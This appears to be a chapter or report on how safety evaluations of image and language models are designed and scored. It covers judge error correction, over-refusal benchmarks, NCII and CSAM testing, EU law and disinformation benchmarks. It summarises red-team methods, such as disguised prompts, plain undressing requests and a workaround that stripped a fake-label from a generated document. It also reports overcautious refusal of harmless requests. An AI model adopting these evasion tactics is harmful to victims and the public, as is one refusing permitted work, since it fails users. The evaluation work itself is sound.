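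*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (Schneider and Hagendorff, 2024) tested ten of the most downloaded Stable Diffusion models, five from Hugging Face and five from CivitAI, by generating 24,000 images from prompts for nudity, violence and compromising scenes with public figures. A commercial classifier rated 35.5 per cent of the images safe on average, ranging from 18 per cent for the least safe model to 55 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3. No model refused any prompt, so these safe images were all failed attempts. The public figures were mostly unrecognisable or unrealistic. Schneider and Hagendorff judged the danger from those pictures low, but they rightly did not treat the models' poor results as a safeguard and warned that the danger could grow as the models improved.

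### Hard cases

The three definitions are easy to apply to a blank refusal or a perfect forgery, but many outputs fall between the two, and testers have to decide in advance how to count them.

If a user asks for a nude and the model produces a clothed figure, this counts as a failed attempt, because the model didn't refuse but the picture doesn't contain what the user asked for. Failed attempts can have different causes, and a model's results in other categories can help to identify them. Zhang and colleagues tested eight open-weight image models and found that PixArt-alpha produced the requested content for only 20.8 per cent of explicit sexual prompts, but for 92.8 per cent of prompts about weapons and conflict. General incompetence is therefore unlikely to explain its failures on explicit prompts. The researchers found its pictures less explicit than the prompts, and they suspect that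 the developers built a suppression of sexual content into the weights. Gaps in the training data could also produce this pattern unintentionally. In Schneider and Hagendorff's study, 54 per cent of the pictures of naked men stopped at the waist, while only 18 per cent of those of naked women had the genitals covered or left out, most likely because the training data contained more naked women.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) reach a different result for PixArt-alpha in *T2ISafety*, naming it among the models most prone to sexual content. They report a safety rate, the share of pictures that their judge considers safe. The two benchmarks use different prompts and also put different questions to their judges. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang and colleagues tell their judge which harmful elements the prompt was meant to produce and ask whether the picture contains them. Li and colleagues ask whether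 the picture falls under any of their unsafe categories. A suggestive picture of a clothed person could therefore count as a failed attempt in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* but as unsafe in *T2ISafety*. PixArt-alpha's results fit this explanation, since its rate of harmful pictures in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* was 59.5 per cent for borderline sexual prompts, almost three times its rate for explicit ones.

The choice of prompts also affects violation rates. Zhang and colleagues tried their candidate prompts on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and discarded those that failed to produce the intended content. This gives a set of clear, effective prompts, but it also raises the violation rates, most of all for the two models used in the selection. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average of the eight models, 92.3 per cent. It may really be the riskiest, but the selection also raised its rate.

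In one borderline case for text, a language model writes a false news article and adds a line saying that the story is invented. DeflectBench, a benchmark of disinformation requests, calls this labelled compliance. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automatic judges, uses a five-level scale on which it counts as harmful. The levels are outright refusal (1), an evasive answer (2), partial help with significant caveats (3), help with reservations or disclaimers (4) and full help (5), and levels 3 to 5 count as harmful. For disinformation this seems right, because the person who asked for the article can delete that line before posting it.

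The same scale is harder to defend for an answer that complies but contains nothing useful. The labellers rated willingness, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. That is reasonable for studying whether safety training holds, but less suitable for estimating harm. If a violation is defined as the content asked for, an empty answer is a failed attempt. Some testers, such as CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, avoid the choice by scoring detail separately. For disinformation, which is meant to be false, the relevant detail is whatever makes the story believable.

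A model may also refuse in its first sentence and then comply in the next paragraph. Early tests, which searched answers for words such as "sorry", would have counted this as a refusal. The judge has to read the whole answer to classify it.

### Over-refusal and harmless requests

A model that declines every request has a violation rate of zero but is useless. Testers therefore also send harmless requests and measure over-refusal, the share of these that the model declines. The most informative harmless requests resemble harmful ones, because few models decline obviously harmless ones, such as a request to write a birthday card.

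*FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar topic. Experienced testers wrote the harmful requests, which concern weapons, political violence and crime, to get around safeguards. For example, a request for a laboratory protocol for a chemical weapon is paired with a request for the same kind of protocol for a common medicine. A model that reacts only to the topic will refuse both, which lowers its risk score but raises its over-refusal score.

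For every harmful request, an expert wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer contains specific, usable help. Three language models answer each question, the majority decides, and the answer's risk score is the percentage of questions decided as yes. The average risk score isn't a violation rate, because an average of 25 could mean that a quarter of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer contained a quarter of the harmful details. The method handles empty answers well, since an answer without useful detail scores close to zero however willing it sounds.

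| Open-weight model | Risk score | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.65 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.98 | 1.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.41 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.57 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.6 |

The paper's abstract gives DeepSeek-R1's over-refusal as 0.06, but with 500 requests the smallest possible score above zero is 0.2, so the table's figure must be right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a proprietary model, had the lowest risk score of the 26 models tested, 14.09, but declined 21.8 per cent of the harmless requests. Without the harmless half of the test, it would have looked best. Llama 3.1 405B's risk score was within nine points of Claude's, and it declined less than a quarter as many harmless requests. An open-weight language model can evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones quite well, at least if nobody has tampered with it.

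Newer models have lower risk scores. On Scale AI's current *Fortress* leaderboard, which adds private prompts to the public ones, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 13.4, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 15.6, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, scores 18.7. If a provider's filter blocks a request before it reaches the model, the leaderboard gives a harmful request a risk score of zero and doesn't count a harmless one as refused. A provider that blocked every request would therefore get a perfect score on both measures. This rule can only improve the scores of models behind an API, because it doesn't affect a downloaded model that someone runs without a filter.

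Others have built similar tests. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) pairs 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean with harmless ones. *OVERT* (2025), a test for image generators, contains 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones in the same nine categories.

An image model that never refuses will score zero for over-refusal even if it handles harmless requests badly. For a model that can't refuse, a paired harmless request is therefore useful mainly for checking whether it can still draw what the prompt describes. Zhang and colleagues looked for this kind of failure when they applied nine safeguards to Stable Diffusion 1.4. A concept-erasure method called MACE cut the violation rate for sexual prompts from 97.6 to 19.0 per cent, but it also lowered a standard score of how well pictures match their prompts from 31.0 to 25.1. Part of the drop in violations may have come from the model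 following all prompts less closely. Another method, TRCE, cut the violation rate to 3.2 per cent and left the matching score almost unchanged at 30.5.

### Who decides what an output is

Every rate so far depends on a judge, the person or model that sorts the outputs. Human labellers set the standard, but they are slow and don't always agree. For *T2ISafety*, two people labelled each picture independently. When they disagreed, a third person labelled it too and the majority decided. The researchers used the resulting 68,000 labelled pictures to train an automatic judge, ImageGuard.

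Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that it flags, and specificity is the share of other outputs that it correctly leaves alone. Many papers instead report F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are violations:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

A perfect judge has an F1 score of 1. On the toxic-content part of Li and colleagues' test set, where a judge also had to name the right category, ImageGuard scored 0.78, GPT-4o 0.47 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.14. But the test pictures resembled those ImageGuard had trained on, and its F1 was about 0.7 on three other collections. An older judge scored 0.94 on its own data but only 0.50 and 0.18 on two of these collections. Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker never scored above 0.36.

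Hoag and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models on 14,809 pictures that people had labelled. The best, a version of Qwen3-VL, classified 67.7 per cent of them correctly and had an F1 of 71.3 per cent. The researchers withheld what the prompt had asked for, to avoid biasing the model. Zhang and colleagues specified what their judge, a much smaller model, should look for, and it classified 91.8 per cent of risky images correctly. The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the hint, but looking for a particular object is surely easier than deciding whether a picture shows anything protected.

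*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that judges of text are less reliable than claimed. The study compared four widely used safety judges with human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight language models. On a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time, the judges' accuracy was often close to 50 per cent. Accuracy also varied with the model that produced the answers. For plain harmful requests, one judge was right about 45 per cent of answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 per cent of answers from a Gemma model. Agreement between judges was little evidence that they were right, because for some kinds of request they were nearly unanimous and wrong.

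Those figures exaggerate the problem for everyday testing because, to save labour, people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had flagged. This left out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right, and it also means that the study can't show how many violations that first judge missed. Knight and colleagues got better results with narrow questions, such as whether a text names a specific quantity, which leave less room for error than asking whether it is harmful. The majority vote of their three judges had a precision of 92 per cent and a sensitivity of 94 per cent when compared with human answers.

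### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a tester knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra can remove the bias from a violation rate. The judge flags true violations at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and flags everything else at a rate of 1 − specificity. So

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

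true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, which is better than most of those above. It reports a violation rate of 20 per cent for one model and 6 per cent for another. The corrected rates are

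(0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.85 = 17.6 per cent

(0.06 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.85 = 1.2 per cent

Correcting for the judge's errors widens the gap between the models from roughly threefold to fifteenfold. Out of 1,000 requests to the safer model, about 12 led to violations, and the judge flagged 11 of them. It also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the other 988 outputs, so 49 of that model's 60 apparent violations were false alarms. With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above.

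The fifteenfold gap depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.95, the corrected rates would be 18.6 and 2.3 per cent, an eightfold gap. If it were 0.94, the safer model's rate would be zero. A tester has to estimate specificity from outputs that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. For a test with 1,000 requests and 100 violating and 100 harmless outputs labelled by people, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives the safer model a rate of 1.2 per cent, plus or minus about 5 points. The difference between the two models, about 16 points, is much better established than the ratio. For a model with few violations, labelling more harmless outputs reduces the uncertainty most, because false alarms cause most of it.

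A judge that misses most faults causes the opposite problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), automatic judges of customer-service agents caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found. When such a judge reports almost no faults, the true rate could be nearly anything, and only human labels can narrow it down.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on every model. If so, correction changes the gaps between models but not their order; otherwise, the order can be wrong too. Suppose two models both have a true violation rate of 10 per cent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both but a specificity of 0.95 for one and 0.85 for the other. The observed rates would be 13.5 and 22.5 per cent. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences when judges marked biology answers. For one judge, sensitivity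 + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In the harder of the two subjects tested, applying one correction to both models gave the wrong winner with high confidence. The same problem arises in any comparison between a language model and an image model, because text and images are scored by different judges, and each judge needs its own human-labelled sample.

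Sony AI's results show what can happen without one. From the accuracy and F1 of its detector and the numbers of pictures with and without the target, one can work out a sensitivity of about 0.86 and a specificity of about 0.52. Applied to FLUX.1-dev's observed rate of 34 per cent, the correction gives

(0.34 + 0.52 − 1) / (0.86 + 0.52 − 1) = −0.14 / 0.38 = −37 per cent

which is impossible. A detector that wrongly flagged 48 per cent of ordinary pictures could hardly flag less than 48 per cent of the pictures a model returned. Yet it flagged only 34 to 44 per cent of those from the three open-weight models, which refused nothing and so returned a picture for every prompt. The detector must have made fewer false alarms on the benchmark's pictures than on the labelled ones. One likely reason is that the human labellers recorded whether a picture showed one particular character, person or logo,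 while the detector looked for any at all. If a search for one superhero turned up another, the detector would be right to flag the picture and would still lose a point. Hoag and colleagues did not have people label the pictures from the benchmark itself, so the detector's error rate on them is unknown, and with it the true rate behind each model's score.

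## Tests for non-consensual intimate imagery

A judge can see nudity or sexual activity in a picture, but not the other facts that make it NCII, which are that the person is identifiable and did not consent. To decide whether the person is identifiable, the judge needs something to compare the face with, such as the photograph the user supplied. The judge cannot determine consent by comparing images, because a stranger could use a woman's holiday photos to make the same nude portrait that she might make of herself with an image model.

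Lawmakers define consent by what happened before the image was made. The ban in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) applies unless the person depicted gave "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation". A signed form might prove this, but an image model has no access to the form, and a user can falsely claim consent in a prompt.

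Testers send requests without evidence of consent and decide in advance to count every nude picture of an identifiable person as a violation. This seems reasonable, since a model that undresses a stranger in a photograph would do so whether or not the stranger consented. The resulting violation rate shows whether people could use a model for abuse, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

Software can partly automate the check on identity. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026), in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, combine a nudity detector with a face-recognition network such as ArcFace. The network turns each face into a list of numbers, and two photographs of the same person should give similar lists. If a is the list for the supplied photograph and b the list for the output, the usual measure of similarity is

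similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 when the two lists are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated. A program can then flag an output if it contains nudity and the similarity is above a chosen threshold.

Bouchaud and Faddoul call the threshold arbitrary. If it is too low, the program flags pictures of people who merely resemble the victim, and if it is too high, the program misses edits that slightly change her face. Nudity detectors also miss sexual edits that leave a person's clothes on, which some users request. When a user asks for a celebrity by name, the program has no supplied photograph to compare, so it would need a separate way to recognise famous faces.

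The EU definition excludes edits to an already intimate picture, such as replacing the background, if they neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown. A judge applying it to an image editor therefore has to compare the pictures from before and after the edit.

### Cinder's evaluation of FLUX.2

*Capable, Open, and Safe* (Black Forest Labs, February 2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from Cinder, a trust-and-safety firm. Cinder tested the five open-weight FLUX.2 models for NCII and CSAM before their release. The largest, FLUX.2 [dev], has 32 billion parameters. The four [klein] models have 4 to 9 billion and are small enough for many people to run at home.

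Black Forest Labs built two safeguards into the weights. It filtered nudity, pornography and known CSAM out of the training data, working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that gets such material removed from the internet, on the CSAM. It then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress unwanted concepts when generating images from text and when editing supplied images. Outside the weights, the company provides filters with its open models, moderates its hosted service, and asks websites to take down material that breaks its terms. The licences of its most capable open models require users to run filters.

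Cinder used about 3,800 prompts. Some asked for prohibited content directly, and others disguised the request, placed it in an innocent context or built the scene from features that were harmless on their own. The editing prompts came with one or more pictures and asked the model to undress a person, make someone look younger, or combine people or pictures into a prohibited scene. Cinder ran the prompts on checkpoints saved at early, intermediate and final stages of training. It also tested other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

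For NCII, human labellers considered whether the output showed someone undressed and whether that person was identifiable from the prompt, the supplied pictures or general knowledge. Including general knowledge covers celebrities, whom an automatic comparison of faces would miss. The labellers also noted how a model avoided the prohibited content, for example by ignoring the instruction, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. These notes distinguish between outputs that would otherwise all count as failed attempts.

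Black Forest Labs reports that its five models had less than a tenth as many "vulnerabilities" as the other open-weight models. Its post-training cut vulnerabilities by 77 to 98 per cent compared with earlier checkpoints. The [klein] models had the fewest.

The reduction from post-training is better evidence for the safeguards than the comparison with rivals. An earlier checkpoint of the same model shares the final version's architecture and most of its training, so there are fewer other explanations for the reduction. But the company reports no results for harmless requests, so some of the reduction could have come from the fine-tuning making the models worse at drawing people in general.

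Black Forest Labs also had a chance to prepare for the evaluation that the other developers did not. It used Cinder's results on early checkpoints to refine its fine-tuning, then compared the finished models with rivals on the same evaluation. FLUX.2 may well be safer, but some of the tenfold difference could come from fitting the safeguards to this particular test. Testing the models on new prompts that none of the developers had used would show how much.

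The published chart gives each model's violation rate only relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so it doesn't show how often any model produced prohibited content. A FLUX.2 model with 5 per cent of Hunyuan's rate would have produced it for 4 per cent of prompts, or about 152 of 3,800, if Hunyuan's rate was 80 per cent, but for 0.5 per cent, or 19 prompts, if Hunyuan's rate was 10 per cent. The chart also combines results for NCII and CSAM, and for text-to-image and editing prompts, although some models could do only one of those two tasks. It shows a general quality rating beside each rate.

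Black Forest Labs, which had an interest in the outcome, paid for the evaluation and published the results itself. Its post omits the counts and the prompts, so outsiders can't check the calculation or repeat the test. Withholding the prompts is sensible because abusers could use them, but publishing the counts would carry little risk.

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that Cinder's evaluation could not measure how well the safeguards withstand fine-tuning or LoRAs, small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. The company expects its safeguards to make such tampering harder than with other models. That is plausible, but Cinder's results don't show this, because Cinder tested the weights only as the company had trained them.

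According to Black Forest Labs, further tests with Cinder suggested that standard moderation in deployment can nearly eliminate the remaining violations. This is useful to a business that runs FLUX.2 as a service, but a home user can leave the moderation out. The two smallest [klein] models are also released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict use or require a filter.

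### AI Forensics' audit of Hugging Face

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates digital platforms, checked how common such moderation is in Hugging Face Spaces (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026, *Unmoderated by Design*). Spaces are web pages where anyone can run a model in the browser, usually for free. A Space puts software around a model's weights, and the Space's author decides whether that software includes a filter.

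On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks. They used GLM-5.2, a language model, to read the source code of those that output images or video. It found that only 3 per cent checked outputs and none checked users' prompts or pictures. The few Spaces with a check mostly used Stable Diffusion's built-in safety checker, the detector that performed poorly in *T2ISafety*. GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code, and the code might not show filters on outside servers that a Space relies on. But these errors would have to be very common to change the conclusion that few developers add a filter.

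A missing filter would matter less if the models themselves could not produce intimate images, so the researchers tested nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked most relevant for image editing. They gave each model a picture of an AI-generated person and the same plain request to undress that person, without disguised wording or any other attack. Seven of the nine models complied.

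One success is enough to show that a model's safeguards do not reliably block the simplest request. It says little about how often the model complies. If the researchers made one picture per model and a model complied, the data are compatible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level with any compliance rate above 5 per cent. More generally, after k attempts without a violation, the highest rate still compatible with the result is

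1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is 95 per cent for one attempt, 14 per cent for 20 and 3 per cent for 100. The two models that did not comply could therefore still be quite unsafe. A harmless edit of the same photograph would have helped to show whether a safeguard or a lack of skill stopped them.

Nine models are also too few to estimate how common the problem is. If they were a random sample of image editors, seven out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 40 to 97 per cent. The researchers chose them because they powered prominent Spaces, so the result describes the editors that visitors were likely to find. That is arguably more useful than an average over thousands of obscure ones. The test can't rank the seven that complied, because one plain request does not distinguish a model that always complies from one that usually doesn't. Cinder's harder and more varied prompts are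 better suited to ranking models, but the published chart omits the absolute rates, which AI Forensics' simple count provides.

To learn what people ask image editors to do, the researchers also ran their own Spaces for a week, which looked like image editors but returned an error message to every user. They recorded 1,081 distinct requests in 33 languages. Gemma 4, a vision-language model, sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand.

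It classified 73 per cent of the requests, or about 790, as sexual. Of these, 83 per cent were for undressing or otherwise sexualising a person in the supplied picture, or about six in ten of all requests. The targets were women in 95 per cent of those cases. About 53 requests, or 6.7 per cent of the sexual ones, concerned a minor. Only 3.6 per cent of all requests involved a recognisable public figure, so tests that use celebrities miss most of what these users wanted. But the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other people were real or whether any had consented.

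Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 per cent a lower bound for such Spaces, because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. But the true share could be lower, because someone looking for an unfiltered editor may reword a request several times or try one Space after another, while someone who wants to remove a background may give up after one error message. The researchers removed duplicates, but reworded requests would still add to the count. To protect users' privacy they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the requests. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking editors receive large numbers of sexual requests, but 73 per cent is not a reliable estimate for Hugging Face as a whole.

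After the audit, some people argued that Hugging Face could not moderate Spaces because their creators can write any code they like. Bouchaud and Faddoul responded in August with a program that queries Spaces automatically and uses the combination of face comparison and nudity detection to find those that can undress people. It found several. The approach should work on most image editors on the site, since 83 per cent of the 55 most popular ones use Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send them requests. Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates, so it is unclear how many harmless Spaces the program would flag or how many harmful ones it would miss.

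### Testing without real victims

The most direct test would use photographs of real people, but a successful attempt would produce the abuse the test is meant to prevent, and may also be a crime. Bailie (2026) compares the laws of several countries in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create, or ask someone else to create, an intimate image of a person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. In South Korea, creating a sexually explicit deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one carries up to three, so a tester there could break the law by keeping the results.

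Most testers use images of AI-generated people, because photographs of consenting adults could leak and it would be difficult to recruit enough volunteers of different ages and appearances. An image-editing model has no obvious way to tell a realistic synthetic face from a photograph of an unknown person, so it should respond to both in about the same way. The output isn't strictly NCII, because it doesn't depict a real person, but it shows that the model could produce NCII from a real photograph. Testers can't use AI-generated faces to check whether a model protects celebrities in particular, because that safeguard depends on recognising them.

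In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) used this method on 155 phone apps that move a face from one picture to another. They took the faces from pictures of clothed people generated with FLUX.2, and the nude bodies from a website of AI-generated pornography. Nudity detectors may work less well for some skin tones or for one sex, so the researchers tried four pairs of pictures on each app, covering men and women with light and dark skin. They avoided pictures of sexual acts to limit their distress.

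The researchers also separated refusals from technical faults. If an app returned a vague error message for a nude picture, they tried a swap with clothed pictures only. If that worked, they concluded that the app had blocked the nudity, and if it also failed, they excluded the app. This is a simple form of paired harmless request. They found that 70 per cent of the apps had no technical safeguard against nude swaps (80 per cent on Apple's store and 59 per cent on Google's). The apps are finished products rather than open-weight models, but the same control would work for an image editor.

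Synthetic subjects do not solve the problem for CSAM, since wholly artificial sexual images of children also count as abuse material. A developer may therefore have to commit a serious crime to test whether a safeguard works. Before Britain changed its law, a UK government policy paper said that, as a result, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail". Black Forest Labs reports that Cinder's labellers classified outputs as potential CSAM, but it does not explain the legal arrangements for producing and handling them.

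In November 2025 Britain proposed letting approved organisations test AI models before release for their ability to generate child abuse images, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. Under the plan described in the policy paper, ministers may make regulations that give people they have authorised a defence against the relevant offences. Independent researchers without authorisation would not have this defence. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also contains a section on AI tools for generating child abuse images, but in August 2026 the official text still marked that section as not yet in force.

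Federal law poses a similar obstacle for American testers. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but stricter federal laws still apply there, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn proposes a narrow federal exemption for companies that test their own models. The Justice Department could also promise not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security research in 2022.

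Where testing on the real material is illegal, researchers can substitute a harmless concept with a similar structure. *Modal Aphasia* used feet, and Creţu and colleagues used children wearing glasses, which requires a model to combine two things it may have learned separately. With these substitutes, researchers can test many prompts and publish their results in full. But the tests evaluate a protection method and don't show how well any released model is protected. A method that suppresses glasses may also work less well for nudity, which takes many more forms.

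Another approach is to inspect a model without generating any images. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for signs of abusive fine-tuning in the weights and in the early stages of generation, before an image exists. This could help police examine a suspect's model, but the paper leaves controlled experiments to future work.

### The European ban and reasonable safeguards

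The EU ban, in force since 2 December 2026, covers CSAM as well as NCII. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban.

The European Union regulation prohibits companies from supplying a system whose intended purpose is to make such pictures. It also prohibits supplying a general-purpose system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if such pictures are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without "significant technical modification". A person or company that uses a system breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

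The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, describe what counts as reasonable and adequate. They list possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, and abuse detection. The measures must be reasonable for the particular system, match the state of the art, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such pictures, even when users try foreseeable workarounds that need no significant technical modification.

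A developer would therefore need evidence from tests, and probably more than either Cinder's chart or AI Forensics' single request provides. A rate relative to the worst competitor does not show how likely a violation is, because a model could be ten times safer than its rivals and still fail often. One successful plain request is good evidence that the outcome is foreseeable, but repeated attempts are needed to show that it is reproducible. Bouchaud and Semenzin draw no legal conclusions from their audit.

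The regulation does not say what counts as a "significant technical modification", which matters a lot for open-weight models. Removing Stable Diffusion's safety checker requires changing one line of code, which hardly seems significant. If the authorities agree, a developer who relies on a removable filter may not have an adequate safeguard. Fine-tuning a model on explicit pictures takes more work, but downloading a LoRA that someone else has made takes very little.

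It is also unclear how far the ban applies to developers who publish only weights, because it covers AI systems, and weights alone are a model rather than a system. The recitals mention open-source releases only to explain that a developer's method of distribution affects which corrections are reasonable after people have misused a system. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) urged the EU in October to make sure its rules cover the misuse of open-weight models. They searched 200 websites and linked 50 of the European Parliament's 720 members, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. For most of the 50, they found a page with the member's name, a link to a tool or a leftover search result. They found manipulated pictures still online for eight, all women.

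Testers have somewhat clearer protection. A picture of an AI-generated adult does not show an identifiable person, so making one in a test should fall outside the ban on NCII. Under the recitals, the ban on CSAM should not prevent activities such as evaluation and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. This applies only where national law already provides a defence, so a test that is lawful in one member state may be a crime in another.

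The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still reachable from the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect. Together, the ten sites received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU.

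## Tests for disinformation in text and pictures

Language and image models can both produce disinformation, so a tester can compare them on the same false claim by asking one for a news story and the other for a photograph. These tests are also easier to run than tests for intimate imagery, because writing a false story about a politician in a laboratory is seldom a crime, although the story could defame someone if it leaked. The main difficulty is deciding which outputs count as violations.

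### Satire, opinion and deceit

On 31 January 2026, a parody account on X posted AI-generated pictures of Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, as a child with his mother and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. All the pictures carried the account's watermark, and the account joked about having faked one of them. Other people then shared them as real photographs, a claim that PolitiFact (2026) gave its worst rating. Because the pictures were the same in both uses, a judge who saw only the pictures could not have told satire from deceit. Text has the same problem, since a novelist and a propagandist may want the same paragraph.

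A label marking output as fake helps only until someone removes it. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, gave an example in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). His team asked ChatGPT for a government document that would prove a cover-up of election fraud. The model refused, but offered a version that was marked as fake and came from a department with a joke name. A faster ChatGPT model then removed the mark and inserted the real department's name. A tester who checked only the first model's output would probably have recorded that the safeguard worked.

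Falsehood is not a perfect criterion either. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) point out that Russian campaigns have spread both a false story about President Zelensky buying Hitler's former mountain retreat and the argument that Ukraine can't win. The argument is a prediction, so nobody can yet say whether it is true. They therefore count a post as a violation if it promotes a claim from a state campaign, unless an automatic fact-check has found the claim true. This definition covers much more of what propagandists do, but also opinions that people in any democracy are free to hold. A model could commit a violation by helping a columnist argue against military aid.

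### Answering a falsehood and writing one

Many tests of AI and disinformation measure whether a chatbot gives correct answers, and chatbots now do rather well on them. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and the monitoring company NewsGuard asked chatbots 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia, and the chatbots did "surprisingly well". In the Brennan Center's study, every chatbot disputed every election conspiracy theory, even after repeated challenges. But correct answers don't show whether a model will write disinformation when asked, which is what a propagandist needs it to do.

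Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, measured both abilities with the same claims. They invented 540 claims about things that don't exist, such as a fitness band that no company ever sold, and tested six open-weight and four proprietary language models. When asked for their view, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of the claims. The researchers then had each model play a participant in an online discussion who believed the claim and wanted to persuade others. Eight of the ten models wrote a post for every claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times out of 540 and Claude Opus 5 three times.

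These numbers are weak evidence about safeguards against harmful lies, because few people would be harmed by believing in a fictional fitness band, and the instructions told the model that it believed the claim. They do show that models will usually write in favour of claims they don't accept when asked directly. GPT-5.5 accepted only 2.6 per cent of the claims but wrote all 540 posts. A good score on question answering is therefore no evidence that a model will refuse to write disinformation.

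### InfoOps Bench

Quelle and colleagues test language models with claims already in circulation. Their software collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to Russia, China and Iran, and extracts the claims. A language model rates how harmful each claim would be if it were false and many people believed it. Every week the researchers take 50 of the claims rated more harmful and ask each model for social media content that supports them. They phrase the request in four ways, from a plain instruction to one that gives the model a persona, and never mention disinformation or where the claim came from.

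An automatic judge then checks whether the response contains something a person could post, and whether the model amplified the claim with invented details, preserved it, weakened it or left it out. Quelle and colleagues count a response as compliance if it amplifies or preserves the claim. The judge agreed with human labels on compliance in 92.3 per cent of cases.

The table below gives the results for July 2026. "No post" is the share of responses with nothing to publish, mostly refusals. "Spread the claim" is the share that complied, which corresponds to a violation rate. The remaining responses were posts that weakened or omitted the claim, which a propagandist would consider failed attempts. The last column shows how often the model complied when the claim was an uncontroversial fact, such as the host city of the 2024 Olympics.

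| Model | Weights | No post (%) | Spread the claim (%) | Other post (%) | Harmless claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 80.9 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Closed | 79.9 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 44.2 | 13.2 | 42.6 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 47.2 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 0.0 | 44.5 | 55.5 | 95 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 0.2 | 49.1 | 50.7 | 96 |
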